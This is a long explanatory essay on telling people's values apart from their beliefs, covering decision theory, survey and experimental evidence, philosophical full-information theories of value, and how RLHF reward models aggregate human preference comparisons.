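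The mistake is harmless if we only want to predict more bets. It matters if Mrs. Smith wants her husband's opinion as a surgeon, or if, to use Tsakas's example, we want to predict whether the other woman will book a holiday for next summer. When the economist Robert Aumann raised the difficulty in a letter, Savage called it serious but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along."

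He also suggested describing the outcomes more fully, as "$50 and the operation has failed" instead of just "$50". Baccelli objects that Savage's theorem would then require Mr. Smith to have preferences about impossible options, such as one that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails.

### Someone who is unsure of her own values

People discussing Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem online have raised a related problem, which arises even for perfectly rational people. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50% chance that inequality is bad in itself and a 50% chance that only poverty is bad. The tax is worth 10 units on the first view and 2 on the second, so she values it at 6. Sam is sure that both concerns matter and gives each half the weight, so he also values the tax at 6. They will agree about every other policy for the same reason.

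New facts about the tax won't distinguish Ruth from Sam. If an economist shows that it will raise less money than expected, both will lower their valuations by the same amount. But if a philosopher convinces Ruth that only poverty is bad, her valuation will fall to 2 while Sam's stays at 6.

Ruth also has a reason to consult a philosopher. Suppose another policy is worth 5 units on either view. Without advice, she picks the tax. If she could first find out which view is right, she would get 10 units from the tax or 5 from the other policy, which averages 7.5. Finding out is therefore worth up to 1.5 units to her and nothing to Sam, so we might tell them apart by watching who seeks moral advice.

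If neither Ruth nor Sam can get advice, they behave identically, even though someone who knew Ruth's values better than she does should help her differently from Sam. Some participants in the discussion replied that an observer who understood Ruth's mind well enough could predict how she would respond to an argument she never hears. That may be right, but the observer would still have to decide whether the argument informs Ruth about what she already values or gives her new values. For most purposes it would be easier to ask Ruth and Sam how sure they are.

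### Asking people what they expect

Economists have often separated preferences from beliefs by assuming that people know the true probabilities. Manski (2004) finds this implausible in *Measuring Expectations*. A teenager deciding whether to go to college would have to know how much a degree raises earnings for someone like her, and labour economists with large datasets disagree about that. A wrong assumption about her beliefs can also mislead economists about what she wants. Manski showed that if students ignore their own ability when they forecast their earnings, an economist who assumes they take it into account may conclude that they don't care how much college pays.

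Manski recommends asking people to state their expectations as percentages. Economists have increasingly done this in surveys since the early 1990s, asking about the chance of losing a job, becoming a victim of crime or dying by a certain age. If Maria puts the chance of job losses at 20 percent and Paul puts it at 50, and we know the risk counts equally for both, we can infer that she minds job losses two and a half times as much as he does.

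His example of a bargaining game shows both what such questions add and where they fall short. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, say $12, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as evidence that they care about fairness. Manski compares proposers who want only their own money with proposers who care equally about both players, and gives each kind three possible expectations:

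| What the proposer expects | Offer if selfish | Offer if fair |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of acceptance rises from 50 percent at $0 to 100 percent at $6 | $3 | $6 |
| The chance rises from 0 at $0 to 100 percent at $6 | $6 | $6 |
| The chance rises from 0 at $0 to 100 percent at $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, so we learn very little from the offer alone. If we also ask what proposers expect, we can separate selfish people from fair ones in the first and third rows, but not in the second, even if they tell us exactly what they expect. To separate them there, we would have to change the game, for instance by taking away the other player's right to refuse. The selfish proposer would then offer nothing, and the fair one would still offer half.

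Some economists think we can learn more from choices alone. An, Hu and Xiao (2018) show that in a model of repeated decisions, such as whether to work each year, data on choices can identify both preferences and expectations, even if the expectations are wrong. The timing of choices might help. A woman in her last year before retirement has little reason to think about how working will affect her future wages, so her decision mostly reflects what she wants now. If younger women with the same tastes choose differently, their expectations may explain why. But we would have to assume that the tastes are the same, and that the model correctly describes how women combine tastes with expectations.

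### When the answers are unreliable

People's stated expectations can also be a result of their choices. Paul may have opposed the tax out of loyalty to his party and picked up the prediction about jobs later, as a respectable reason for his position. He might sincerely believe it. We would then be wrong to treat the prediction as the cause of his opposition, and measuring the prediction more accurately wouldn't fix that mistake. It would help to ask people what they expect before anyone has proposed the tax, or to change their expectations experimentally and see whether their opinions follow.

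Manski acknowledges that people may not have exact probabilities in mind, and suggests letting them give a range. If Paul says the chance of job losses is between 20 and 60 percent, and that risk counts for 10 units in his decision, he could rate the harm itself anywhere from about 17 to 50 units. If he rates it at 50, he cares about job losses as much as Maria does.

Economists often pay people for accurate forecasts, deducting more the further the forecast is from what happens. But this payment is a bet on the outcome. Suppose the woman in Tsakas's example thinks her husband has a 50 percent chance of recovery, and money would be worth three times as much to her if he recovered. By Tsakas's formula, she does best by reporting 75 percent, because the higher report raises her payment if he recovers, when money is worth more to her.

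Tsakas proposes a way around this. Suppose the husband is in a drug trial with a 50 percent chance of getting the drug and a 50 percent chance of getting a placebo. Once we fix whether he recovers, his wife presumably doesn't care which pill he took, so we can pay her for accurate answers about the pills. She says there is an 80 percent chance that he had the drug if he recovers, and a 40 percent chance if he doesn't. If r is her overall probability that he recovers, these answers have to average out to 50 percent:

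0.8 × r + 0.4 × (1 − r) = 0.5

So r is 25 percent. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he takes the placebo, and a 5 percent chance (20 percent of 25 percent) that he takes it and recovers. Her probability that he would recover without the drug is therefore 5/50, or 10 percent.

This is ingenious, but it needs several assumptions that her choices can't test. She must accept that the trial is 50–50, believe that a placebo makes no difference, and have no feelings about which pill he took. A woman whose husband stayed paralysed after a placebo might well resent it. Tsakas replies that when one proxy seems doubtful, we can look for another, such as a gene that half of all men carry. The result can also be sensitive to small errors. If she had said 45 percent instead of 40, the final answer would have been about 6 percent instead of 10.

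Baccelli discusses another remedy, in which we ask Mr. Smith to compare hypothetical outcomes such as "$100 and the operation has succeeded" and "$0 and the operation has failed", or lotteries between them with stated probabilities. His answers show how much he values money in each state, and we can then work out his beliefs from his bets. But nobody could ever actually choose between his wife certainly surviving an operation and certainly dying in it. Baccelli concludes that a complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. Tsakas's method uses only choices, but it requires assumptions that must come from another source, so it does little to help a behaviourist who admits no other evidence.

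### Giving people new information

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by giving information to a random half of a group. If the two halves then differ in their opinions, the information must have caused the difference, whatever reasons people would give for their opinions. Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, did this with about 4,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk and ran follow-up experiments with about 6,000 more.

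People in the informed group entered their household income and saw where it placed them among all Americans. They also saw what they would have earned if economic growth since 1980 had benefited everyone equally, and a chart showing that the economy had grown faster in periods with high top tax rates. Finally, they learned that the estate tax, which the government collects on inheritances, applied only to the largest 0.1 percent of estates. The results included these:

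| Opinion | Share without the information | Change with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5 percent | +10 points |
| Inequality has increased | 73.8 percent | +12 points |
| Taxes on millionaires should rise | 74.0 percent | +5 points |
| The minimum wage should rise | 69.0 percent | +3 points |
| The estate tax should rise | 17.1 percent | +36 points |
| The government can usually be trusted | 15.8 percent | −3 points |

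The informed group became noticeably more worried about inequality but, apart from the estate tax, hardly changed its views on policy. On average, its members wanted the richest 1 percent to pay 0.9 percentage points more of their income in tax, while liberals and conservatives differed by about 10 points on the same question. Support for food stamps did not rise significantly.

The participants were younger and more liberal than Americans in general. Also, 20 percent of the informed group quit the survey, compared with 9 percent of the uninformed group. But none of the main effects changed direction when Kuziemko and colleagues assumed that everyone who quit held typical liberal views, or that they all held typical conservative ones.

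They contacted some of the participants again a month later, and 145 replied. Among them, the effect on the estate tax had fallen from 34 points to 20, though they call it "virtually unchanged" in their introduction. That is still a large effect for a few minutes' reading, but the sample is too small to measure the decline precisely.

### Why was the estate tax different?

When Kuziemko and colleagues asked a new group what share of people who die are subject to the estate tax, only 12 percent chose the right answer from seven options, slightly fewer than would be expected from random guessing. Someone who thinks that most families pay the tax may oppose it for reasons that disappear once she learns that hardly anyone does.

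But correcting this belief doesn't explain the whole effect. The researchers also tested two versions of the estate tax slide by itself. One showed a mansion and said that the tax could help level the playing field, and the other gave only the facts. The factual version raised the share of people who knew the right answer by 38 points, compared with 32 for the emotional one. Yet it raised support for the tax by only 11 points, compared with 29. If the emotional version had worked only by correcting people's beliefs about who pays, it should have raised support no more than the factual one. It probably also made people think about fairness, as the question about American journalists did in the old poll about communist ones.

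Even after reading one of the slides, at most half of the participants gave the right answer. Perhaps the others didn't read it carefully or didn't believe it. Either way, telling people something has a smaller effect than their coming to believe it. If the plain version changed the minds only of people who learned the right answer from it, then about 29 percent of those people changed their minds (11/38).

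### What does a small effect show?

The other results may mean that people's values about redistribution are stable and that facts make little difference to them, or that the information told most people nothing new. Almost three quarters of the uninformed group already thought that inequality had increased, so only 12 more people in every 100 came to think so. Five more in every 100 came to support higher taxes on millionaires. Other information on the slides may have contributed to this effect, but if all of it came from those 12 people changing their belief, about two in five of them changed their view of the tax.

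Other beliefs can also keep a concern from leading to support for a policy. Maria might learn that inequality has grown, think this is terrible, and still expect the government to waste any money it raises. Kuziemko and colleagues tested this by asking some people questions that reminded them what they disliked about politicians. The questions lowered trust in government without making people think poverty was less serious. Support for food stamps and public housing fell by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 4, but support for the minimum wage didn't change, perhaps because employers pay it and no money passes through the government.

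The original information had also lowered trust. It may therefore have raised support for some policies by making people more concerned about inequality, and lowered support for the same policies by making people more suspicious of the government. The small total effect would then be the sum of two larger, opposing effects.

In another follow-up, participants worked out a monthly budget for a poor family like their own and learned how little such a family has to live on. They became more concerned about poverty but barely more supportive of policies against it. When the researchers also told them that food stamps gave such families $150 per person each month, and showed them what a family earns on the minimum wage, support for both policies rose. The effect on food stamps was small compared with the gap between liberals and conservatives. Still, it suggests that some people were already concerned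 about poverty but hadn't connected that concern with the policy.

To show that a disagreement comes from values, researchers would look for people who share all the relevant beliefs and still disagree. They could ask voters how many jobs a tax would destroy, how much of the money the government would waste and who would pay, then correct any mistakes and ask again. If voters who now agreed on all three questions still disagreed about the tax, a difference in values would be a more plausible explanation. We couldn't be certain, because they might disagree on a question nobody asked. Kuziemko and colleagues cite a 2003 study by James Kuklinski and others, in which accurate facts about welfare didn't change people's support for it, even though their earlier beliefs had been badly wrong. They suggest that racial stereotypes may be the reason. But those stereotypes include beliefs, which the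 facts in the study may not have addressed.

Some opinions are hard to classify as either beliefs or values. In the main experiment, 18 percent of the uninformed group agreed that the rich deserve their income, and the information reduced this by 5 points. A person who agrees might mean that most rich people worked hard for their money, and evidence about inheritance and luck could change her mind. Or she might mean that people are entitled to whatever they can earn, however lucky they were, in which case that evidence would be irrelevant. A survey could ask about the two ideas separately. But if she has never distinguished them, there may be no fact about how much each contributes to her opposition to the tax until the survey makes her think about it.

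## Would people agree about values if they knew all the facts?

In an experiment by Kuziemko and colleagues, Americans who learned a few facts about inequality mostly kept their views on policy. They might have changed more of those views if they had learned much more. Several philosophers have proposed that what a person really values, or what is really good for her, is what she would want if she knew everything relevant.

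If everyone could learn the facts they are missing about their own lives and beliefs, perhaps they would stop disagreeing about values. Anna, a hypothetical nineteen-year-old who grew up on a farm in a strict religious community, is deciding whether to leave for the city. We could watch her for years without finding out which life would suit her, and she doesn't know either. She has never lived alone, she can't tell how the farm would feel to her at forty, and she isn't sure that what her elders taught her is true. If she could learn all this, she might see what she wants.

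### Improving on what Anna wants now

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains part of the appeal of full-information accounts. We would like Anna's good to depend on something in Anna, because it's hard to see why she should care about a good that has no connection with what moves her. But her present desires depend partly on ignorance, so these accounts use the desires she would have without that ignorance.

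In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly thinks about the relevant facts. Suppose Anna fears cities because a stranger shouted at her in one when she was five. If the fear would fade once she had dwelt on how rarely such things happen, it is irrational in Brandt's sense. The change has to come from thinking about the facts, without praise, threats or moral language from anybody else. Brandt did not assume that everyone would have the same desires after this therapy.

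Peter Railton noticed that a fully informed Anna's wants would not always suit the real Anna. The informed Anna would not want a street map, for example, because she would already know every street. In papers published in 1986, Railton therefore asked what the informed person would want her actual self to want or pursue. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids. Railton's account of a person's own good allows different people's informed selves to give different advice.

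In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999, first published 1989) defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that, for Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and the ideal conditions are imaginative acquaintance with it. Anna may have no desire for scholarship but wish that she did. If she would still wish this after vividly imagining a scholar's life, scholarship is a value for her. Whether it is a value for other people depends on how widely they share the disposition. Nolan notes that, in the limiting case, a person who calls something valuable may be speaking only for herself.

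In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith claimed that people have reasons for action only if all fully rational people would converge in what they want. As Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, a fully rational person in Smith's sense has no false beliefs and every relevant true one, deliberates correctly, isn't depressed or apathetic, and wants her desires to be coherent and justified.

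### Does everyone have to want the same things?

Smith had given part of his argument in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), the symposium where Lewis's essay first appeared. A citizen of Leningrad who loves her city doesn't think a Berliner is making a mistake by loving Berlin, since each of them loves the place where they grew up. But someone who fights for justice does think that people who care only about themselves are making a mistake. If caring about justice were also just a matter of upbringing, Smith argued, it would make no more sense to disapprove of selfish people than of Berliners. This argument is about how people think of morality, and they might be mistaken.

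It also wouldn't be enough for people to agree by luck. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024) describes a case in which everyone alive wants only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. They would agree completely, but people in another possible world might all want something else, and the moral facts there would then be different. To rule this out, Smith had to claim that every possible rational being would converge.

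Sobel points out that people can agree about reasons without wanting the same things. If Anna would choose the city once she knew everything, her brother can accept that she has a reason to leave, even if he, equally informed, would choose the farm for himself. Full information might well produce this kind of agreement, because what an informed Anna would want is a fact about her that her brother could know. Smith, however, needed them to want the same sort of thing for themselves in the same circumstances.

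No quantity of facts will make everyone prefer beer to wine, so Smith treated a person's tastes as part of the circumstances. He prefers beer, but he agrees that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to go to a bar with good wine. Sobel thinks this works well for tastes but not for ideals, a distinction he borrows from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but would be willing to eat it if he came to like it. He also opposes cruelty, but he wants not to be cruel even in a situation where he would want to be.

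Anna might regard her faith as an ideal, and want to remain devout even if she lost the wish to be, while her brother treats going to church as a matter of taste. To converge, they would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes, and then about the ideals. Some ideals are purely personal. A man may want to dress fashionably no matter what, without thinking that people who dress badly are immoral or irrational. It's hard to say what fact would lead him to give this up.

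Sobel also objects that on Smith's view, if rational people didn't converge, Anna would have no reason even to avoid pain. This objection seems to give good grounds for doubting that her reasons depend on convergence, but it doesn't show that people wouldn't converge.

### Can one person know what every life is like?

Suppose Anna is choosing between life on a farm and life in a city. To choose well, she needs to know what living each life would be like, not just what she would earn. Rosati (1995) uses "Ideal Advisor" to mean an imaginary version of a person who knows what it would be like to live each of her possible lives. This advisor seems able to compare lives that have little in common, because one person knows what all of them are like.

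David Sobel argued in 1994 that a fully informed person may be impossible. He used the example of some Amish people, for whom part of what their life is like is not knowing what else the world offers. Suppose an advisor has to experience both life on an Amish farm and life as a surgeon in Chicago in order to advise Anna. If she has already spent forty years as a surgeon, she can't find out what the farm is like for someone who has never left it. If she lives on the farm first, she can experience it as Anna would, but she then has to judge it from memory after the surgeon's life has changed what she notices and cares about. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel as saying that the limitations full-information accounts remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

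A defender could imagine that the advisor gets amnesia after each life and recovers all her memories at the end. Each life would then be authentic while she lived it. But we would have to predict how somebody reacts to suddenly remembering dozens of lives, many with conflicting loyalties, and it isn't obvious that she would be fit to advise anyone. Sobel also worried that, after knowing far richer lives, she might pity Anna so much that she thought Anna would be better off dead.

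A more modest reply is that people do compare lives. Someone who left a community like Anna's at thirty has lived both inside and outside it, and Anna can usually learn something useful from her without knowing every possible life. This is true, and it explains why information normally helps. But full-information accounts define Anna's good by what the complete comparison would show. If nobody could complete it, someone would have to replace the definition with a less ambitious one, such as what Anna would want if she knew somewhat more, and specify how much more.

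Rosati's other objection is about the advisor's authority. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An advisor who has lived a thousand lives may care about things that don't matter to Anna. If we avoid this by holding Anna's present motives fixed, we may be unable to help her decide what sort of person to become, which is one of the questions she most wants answered. Beaulieu (1997) replies that Anna's ideals are among her motives. If she is timid and wishes she were bold, an advisor can start from that wish and recommend what would make her bolder. That seems right for people who have such ideals, but it is less helpful to someone who doesn't yet know what kind of person she wants to be.

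### Ten lives in three million orders

Loeb raises the related difficulty that what a person ends up wanting may depend on the order in which she learns things. Suppose Anna's advisor experiences the city first. She gets used to privacy and then finds the farm stifling. If she experiences the farm first, she gets used to company at every meal and then finds the city lonely. She ends up with the same information either way. Even ten lives can be experienced in 3,628,800 different orders.

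We could count only the desires that Anna would have whatever order she learned the facts in. But as with Bernheim and Rangel's rule about frames, considering more orders could only remove verdicts, so we might conclude that Anna shouldn't drink from the dirty well but have no verdict on whether she should leave home. We could instead go by the result that most orders produce, but then we would need a reason to treat all orders as equally good ways of learning. A teacher wouldn't treat them as equal, since she would show Anna simple things before complicated ones and probably wouldn't begin with the worst night of a surgeon's career.

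In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul points out that some experiences teach us things we couldn't have learned any other way, such as the taste of a durian. Some of them also change what we care about most. Her best-known example is having a first child. A woman can't know beforehand what it will be like to love her own child, and once she does know, she will judge parenthood by preferences she acquired from becoming a parent.

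Leaving home could change Anna's preferences. She might now rate staying at 8 and leaving at 5, but after some years in the city she would rate staying at 3 and leaving at 9. If she stayed, her ratings would not change. A survey of people who left and people who stayed might find that nearly everyone in both groups is glad of their choice. Even if they were all accurate about their own lives, Anna would still not know which of her two sets of ratings to use.

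Richard Pettigrew has proposed taking a weighted average of the values of a person's present and future selves. With equal weights, staying gets (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5 and leaving gets (5 + 9)/2 = 7, so Anna should go. If her present self gets three quarters of the weight, staying gets 6.75 and leaving gets 6, so she should stay. The answer changes when the weight on her present self passes two thirds. We have assumed that she knows all the ratings exactly, so she can't find the right weight by learning more about the city. Paul suggests that Anna might instead ask herself whether she wants to discover who she would become. She can answer that now, but it is a different question from which life is better for her.

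Many choices are much easier than this. If Anna would rate leaving higher both before and after, the weights don't matter, and asking people who left could settle it.

### How calm, and how imaginative?

Anyone who defines value by an improved version of a person, such as Anna, has to say what counts as an improvement. The online essay *On the limits of idealized values* lists some options. We might give Anna all the relevant information, help her imagine the facts vividly, or remove her biases. Or we might take the end point of a long process of argument, perhaps with voting or negotiation between representatives of different perspectives. These methods may not all produce the same version of Anna.

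Thinking about the facts more vividly isn't necessarily better. Gibbard describes a civil servant who has a good life and doesn't take bribes, but would give in if he dwelt vividly on everything the money could buy. Brandt's therapy seems to imply that his honesty is irrational, but many people would say he does well not to dwell on the money. Thinking more calmly isn't necessarily better either. Someone who thinks about a famine while perfectly calm may decide to give nothing, and someone who has just watched a child starve may give away her savings. We could measure exactly how generous people are in each mood without learning which mood shows what they value.

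Philosophers who define value by how people would respond under ideal conditions can't defend those conditions by saying that people judge value better under them. We would normally defend a set of conditions that way, as when we say that good light is better for judging colours because we make fewer mistakes in it. But these philosophers think of the response "as constituting the relevant normative fact", according to a passage quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, an online post about Sobel's 1994 paper. On their view, there is no earlier fact about value that people could judge more accurately by imagining things calmly or vividly.

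Anna could choose the conditions herself. Perhaps she trusts her judgement most after a night's sleep and a talk with her aunt. This respects the idea that her good depends on her, and in practice it is probably the best we can do. But she may trust different conditions when she is angry with her aunt, and we would then need further conditions to decide which of her opinions to follow. The online essay concludes that the choice is ultimately up to the person. If so, Anna has to make part of the decision that the informed version of her was supposed to make.

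### The birds and the insult

People might disagree less about morality if they knew all the facts, since moral disputes often arise from different beliefs about the world. The philosopher Richard Boyd thought that agreement on the non-moral facts would end almost all ordinary moral disagreement. Brandt had looked for an exception in the 1940s, when he spent time among the Hopi of Arizona. Hopi children caught small birds and played with them roughly, often breaking their legs or wings, and the adults did not seem to object. Brandt considered whether the Hopi thought that birds feel no pain, or that the birds would be rewarded in an afterlife. He found no such belief, and reluctantly concluded that he and the Hopi had a basic difference in attitude.

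In a 2008 paper on moral disagreement, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias discuss an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who were studying what they called a culture of honour in the American South. Employers around the country received a letter from a job applicant who admitted that he had killed a man. The man had boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and then challenged him to a fight. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North. When the applicant had instead stolen cars, the regions hardly differed, so the southerners weren't simply more forgiving. Doris and Plakias argue that people on both sides probably knew the same relevant facts, and that this is a good candidate for a disagreement that more information wouldn't remove.

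A critic can look for a factual disagreement that the researchers missed. Nisbett and Cohen trace the South's culture of honour to herders who lived far from any sheriff and needed a reputation for toughness to protect their animals. Southerners may still believe, without saying so, that a man who ignores an insult will suffer worse later. If northerners don't believe this, the two groups disagree about consequences. Researchers could test this explanation by asking employers what they think would have happened if the applicant had walked away, then comparing only northerners and southerners who gave the same answer.

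The Hopi case is open to a similar reply. Michele Moody-Adams has questioned whether an outsider can know enough about what an action means to the people who do it. Brandt's later theory suggests another reply. The Hopi adults may have known that birds feel pain without ever having dwelt on it vividly. (Most people who eat chicken are in the same position.)

Critics can also explain a disagreement by bias, since somebody who profits from an injustice has a motive not to see it. Sometimes we can check for this, for instance by asking people who have nothing to gain. But bias is a less plausible explanation when both sides are careful and well informed, as Smith now admits. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who think through everything, including each other's arguments. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon concludes that right and wrong depend on principles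 people could justify to one another. To keep his claim that ideal reasoners converge, Smith has to say that at least one of them started from a bad premise. In 1994 he blamed such failures on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now concedes that he couldn't say who was guilty of these without assuming which moral conclusions were correct, and he calls his argument for convergence a failure.

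Smith hasn't given up on moral facts that apply to everyone. He now tries to derive them from what it is to be an agent, meaning a being that acts on its desires and its beliefs about how to satisfy them. If this works, Singer and Scanlon could learn who is right from a philosophical argument, without collecting more facts about people's opinions.

### Could any amount of evidence decide?

Nobody has ever known all the facts, so two people who still disagree might agree if they learned one more, and even when some people agree, others might not. A finite record of people's agreements and disagreements therefore cannot prove or refute the claim that fully informed people would converge, though it can make the claim more or less likely.

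Suppose researchers picked 300 moral disputes at random, supplied the missing facts, and found that all 300 ended. They could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of such disputes would continue once people had the facts. Now suppose a dispute about honour killings continues after ten serious attempts to find a fact that would settle it. If we initially thought such a fact was as likely to exist as not, and each attempt had a 20 percent chance of finding it if it existed, the probability that it exists has fallen to about 10 percent. But the 20 percent is a guess, and someone who expects the fact to be very hard to find would lower their estimate much less.

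Smith originally found some encouragement in the fact that moral arguments have often ended in agreement. Sobel answers that many of those arguments relied on bad logic and false beliefs, often religious ones, and that the people with most reason to object often couldn't. Others were between people who already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing. Better evidence would be very different cultures coming to agree because of facts and good arguments. Even that would only be evidence about actual human beings, while Smith's claim covered every possible rational agent. Sobel remarks that if only actual people counted, we could make ourselves right by killing those who disagree.

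### Five hundred voters in one place

Political scientists can at least study what happens when people know more than usual. In September 2019 James Fishkin and his colleagues brought just over 500 registered voters, chosen to represent the country, to a hotel in Texas for a long weekend event called "America in One Room". The voters read balanced briefing materials on immigration, health care, the economy, foreign policy and the environment. They discussed proposals in moderated small groups and questioned experts from both sides. A control group of more than 800 people answered the same survey questions without attending.

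Participants' opinions changed substantially. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from about 80 percent to about 40. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from about 60 percent to about 20. The parties moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them sharply, and the control group showed no comparable change. In 2021, Fishkin's team held a similar online event about climate and energy, with nearly 1,000 participants and another control group. Participants changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 questions. They generally became more supportive of action on climate change, but differences between the parties remained.

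These effects are much larger than most of those that Kuziemko and colleagues found, and the control groups make it likely that the events caused them. It is less clear that the facts caused them, because the voters also spent days with people they would not normally meet, under moderators who kept everyone polite. In a 2024 follow-up, Fishkin and his colleagues report that the 2019 participants still differed from the control group in how they voted a year later. They explain this by a lasting increase in political engagement, which is different from remembering the briefing.

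Another 2024 study, by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, shows that people can converge without an expert teaching them about the issue. Small groups of British participants wrote down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted a statement meant to express each group's common ground, then revised it after the members criticised it. Members saw the drafts but not one another's opinions. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred these statements to ones written by human mediators, and group members' views often ended up closer together.

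Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer followed a citizens' jury of twelve people considering what to do about a road through an Australian rainforest. Most of the change in the jurors' opinions came while they were gathering information, before the main discussions. Twelve people is a very small sample, but researchers could make the same comparison on a large scale by randomly assigning people to receive only the briefing, only the discussion, both or neither.

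Even if a briefing alone brought people into agreement, we would know only the effect of those facts, in the form and order that the organisers chose. More facts could still lead people to disagree. Two voters might both become more favourable to a new visa when they learn that it will cost less than they feared, and anyone who stopped the experiment there would report convergence. If the voters then learn that most of the benefit goes to the migrants themselves, the one who cares about migrants as much as citizens will like the visa even more, and the one who puts citizens first may turn against it.

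Brandt and Lewis wanted people to have a vivid sense of what the facts are like for those who live with them, and briefing papers also leave out most of that. The organisers could extend the weekend to a year and take every voter to the border, the towns where migrants settle and the towns they left. The voters would learn far more, but someone would have to decide where to take them first.

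## Does human feedback tell an AI system what people value?

The voters in Texas had a long weekend to think about the proposals, but people who help train AI systems usually read a question and two possible answers, pick the one they prefer, and move on to the next pair. Developers use many thousands of these choices to shape how a chatbot replies to everyone else.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers that a language model has written to the same prompt. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers by predicting which ones people would choose. The developer then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. At that stage, the reward model scores large numbers of answers that nobody has looked at, so any mistake in what it learned can affect all of them.

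### Turning choices into scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, the chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the same curve as in the noisy rationality model of the man who ate cake, so a lead of 1 point again means a 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 points means 88 percent. The developer looks for the scores that make people's actual choices most probable.

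*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four things that the Bradley–Terry model assumes about the people who answer, and adds that real data often violate them:

- Their preferences never go round in a circle.
- A single number captures everything they care about in an answer, so accuracy and kindness don't need separate scores.
- Only the difference between two scores affects the choice. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time, A must beat C 88 percent of the time.
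- Each comparison is independent of the others, and it makes no difference who is answering.

Researchers can check these assumptions by collecting more comparisons. The third, for example, makes an exact prediction about A and C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that circles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons, as they could for Guala's car buyer. But a developer who learns that an assumption is false won't know from that which scores to use instead.

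### A winner that depends on the questions

Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Everyone is consistent, and we can ask as many people as we like. Then 60 percent prefer A to both B and C, and everyone prefers B to C.

The Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce all three results. B has to score far above C, and A only slightly above C, which would put A below B even though most people prefer A to B. The model has to compromise, and its compromise depends on how often we asked about each pair:

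| Comparison | Actual share | Model's prediction if we ask about all pairs equally | Model's prediction if we ask about A and B four times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 percent | 42 percent | 55 percent |
| B over C | 100 percent | 82 percent | 79 percent |
| A over C | 60 percent | 78 percent | 81 percent |

When we ask about every pair equally often, B gets the highest score. A overtakes B once we ask people to compare A with B more than twice as often as we ask about each of the other pairs. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and a million more answers in the same proportions would not change the winner.

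Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a general version of this. When the Bradley–Terry model does not match people's choices, training still finds the closest fit, but it weights errors on each pair by how often that pair appears in the data. When the model is right, these weights make no difference, and with enough data the scores reproduce people's choices on every pair that somebody compared.

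A developer could ask about every pair of answers equally often. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data the scores then rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. Here A wins 60 percent of the time, B 70 percent and C 20 percent, so B ranks first. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves the result again and warns that it may not hold if some pairs come up more often than others.

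One reason to prefer B is that nobody ranks it last, while 40 percent of people rank A last. But if we remove C from the list, A wins, so the order of A and B depends on whether we include a third answer that everyone thinks is worse than B. With three answers, we can at least define equal sampling. But a language model can write endless variations on C, and the developer has to decide how many to include.

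Borda count can also reward people for lying. If those who prefer A pretend to like C better than B, B wins only 40 percent of its comparisons, C wins 50 percent, and A comes first with 60 percent. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who give feedback to an AI system can have the same incentive.

### What the comparisons leave out

The 60 percent and the 40 percent in this example might differ in age, income or politics, but the reward model's training data contains only their answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from that data, including who is answering, which instructions they had, and any distractions.

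In one hypothetical case, a chatbot advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, so students who need it may never hear about it.

Suppose 80 percent of students lose 1 unit of utility by reading about a grant they can't get, while the other 20 percent gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. If the second group gained only 2 units, mentioning it would lower the average by 0.4. In both cases, 80 percent of students prefer the answer without the grant and 20 percent prefer the answer with it, so we can't tell the cases apart, however many comparisons we collect. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always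 recover average utility from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data. It is possible in favourable conditions, for instance if hidden context adds the same sort of random noise to the utility of every answer.

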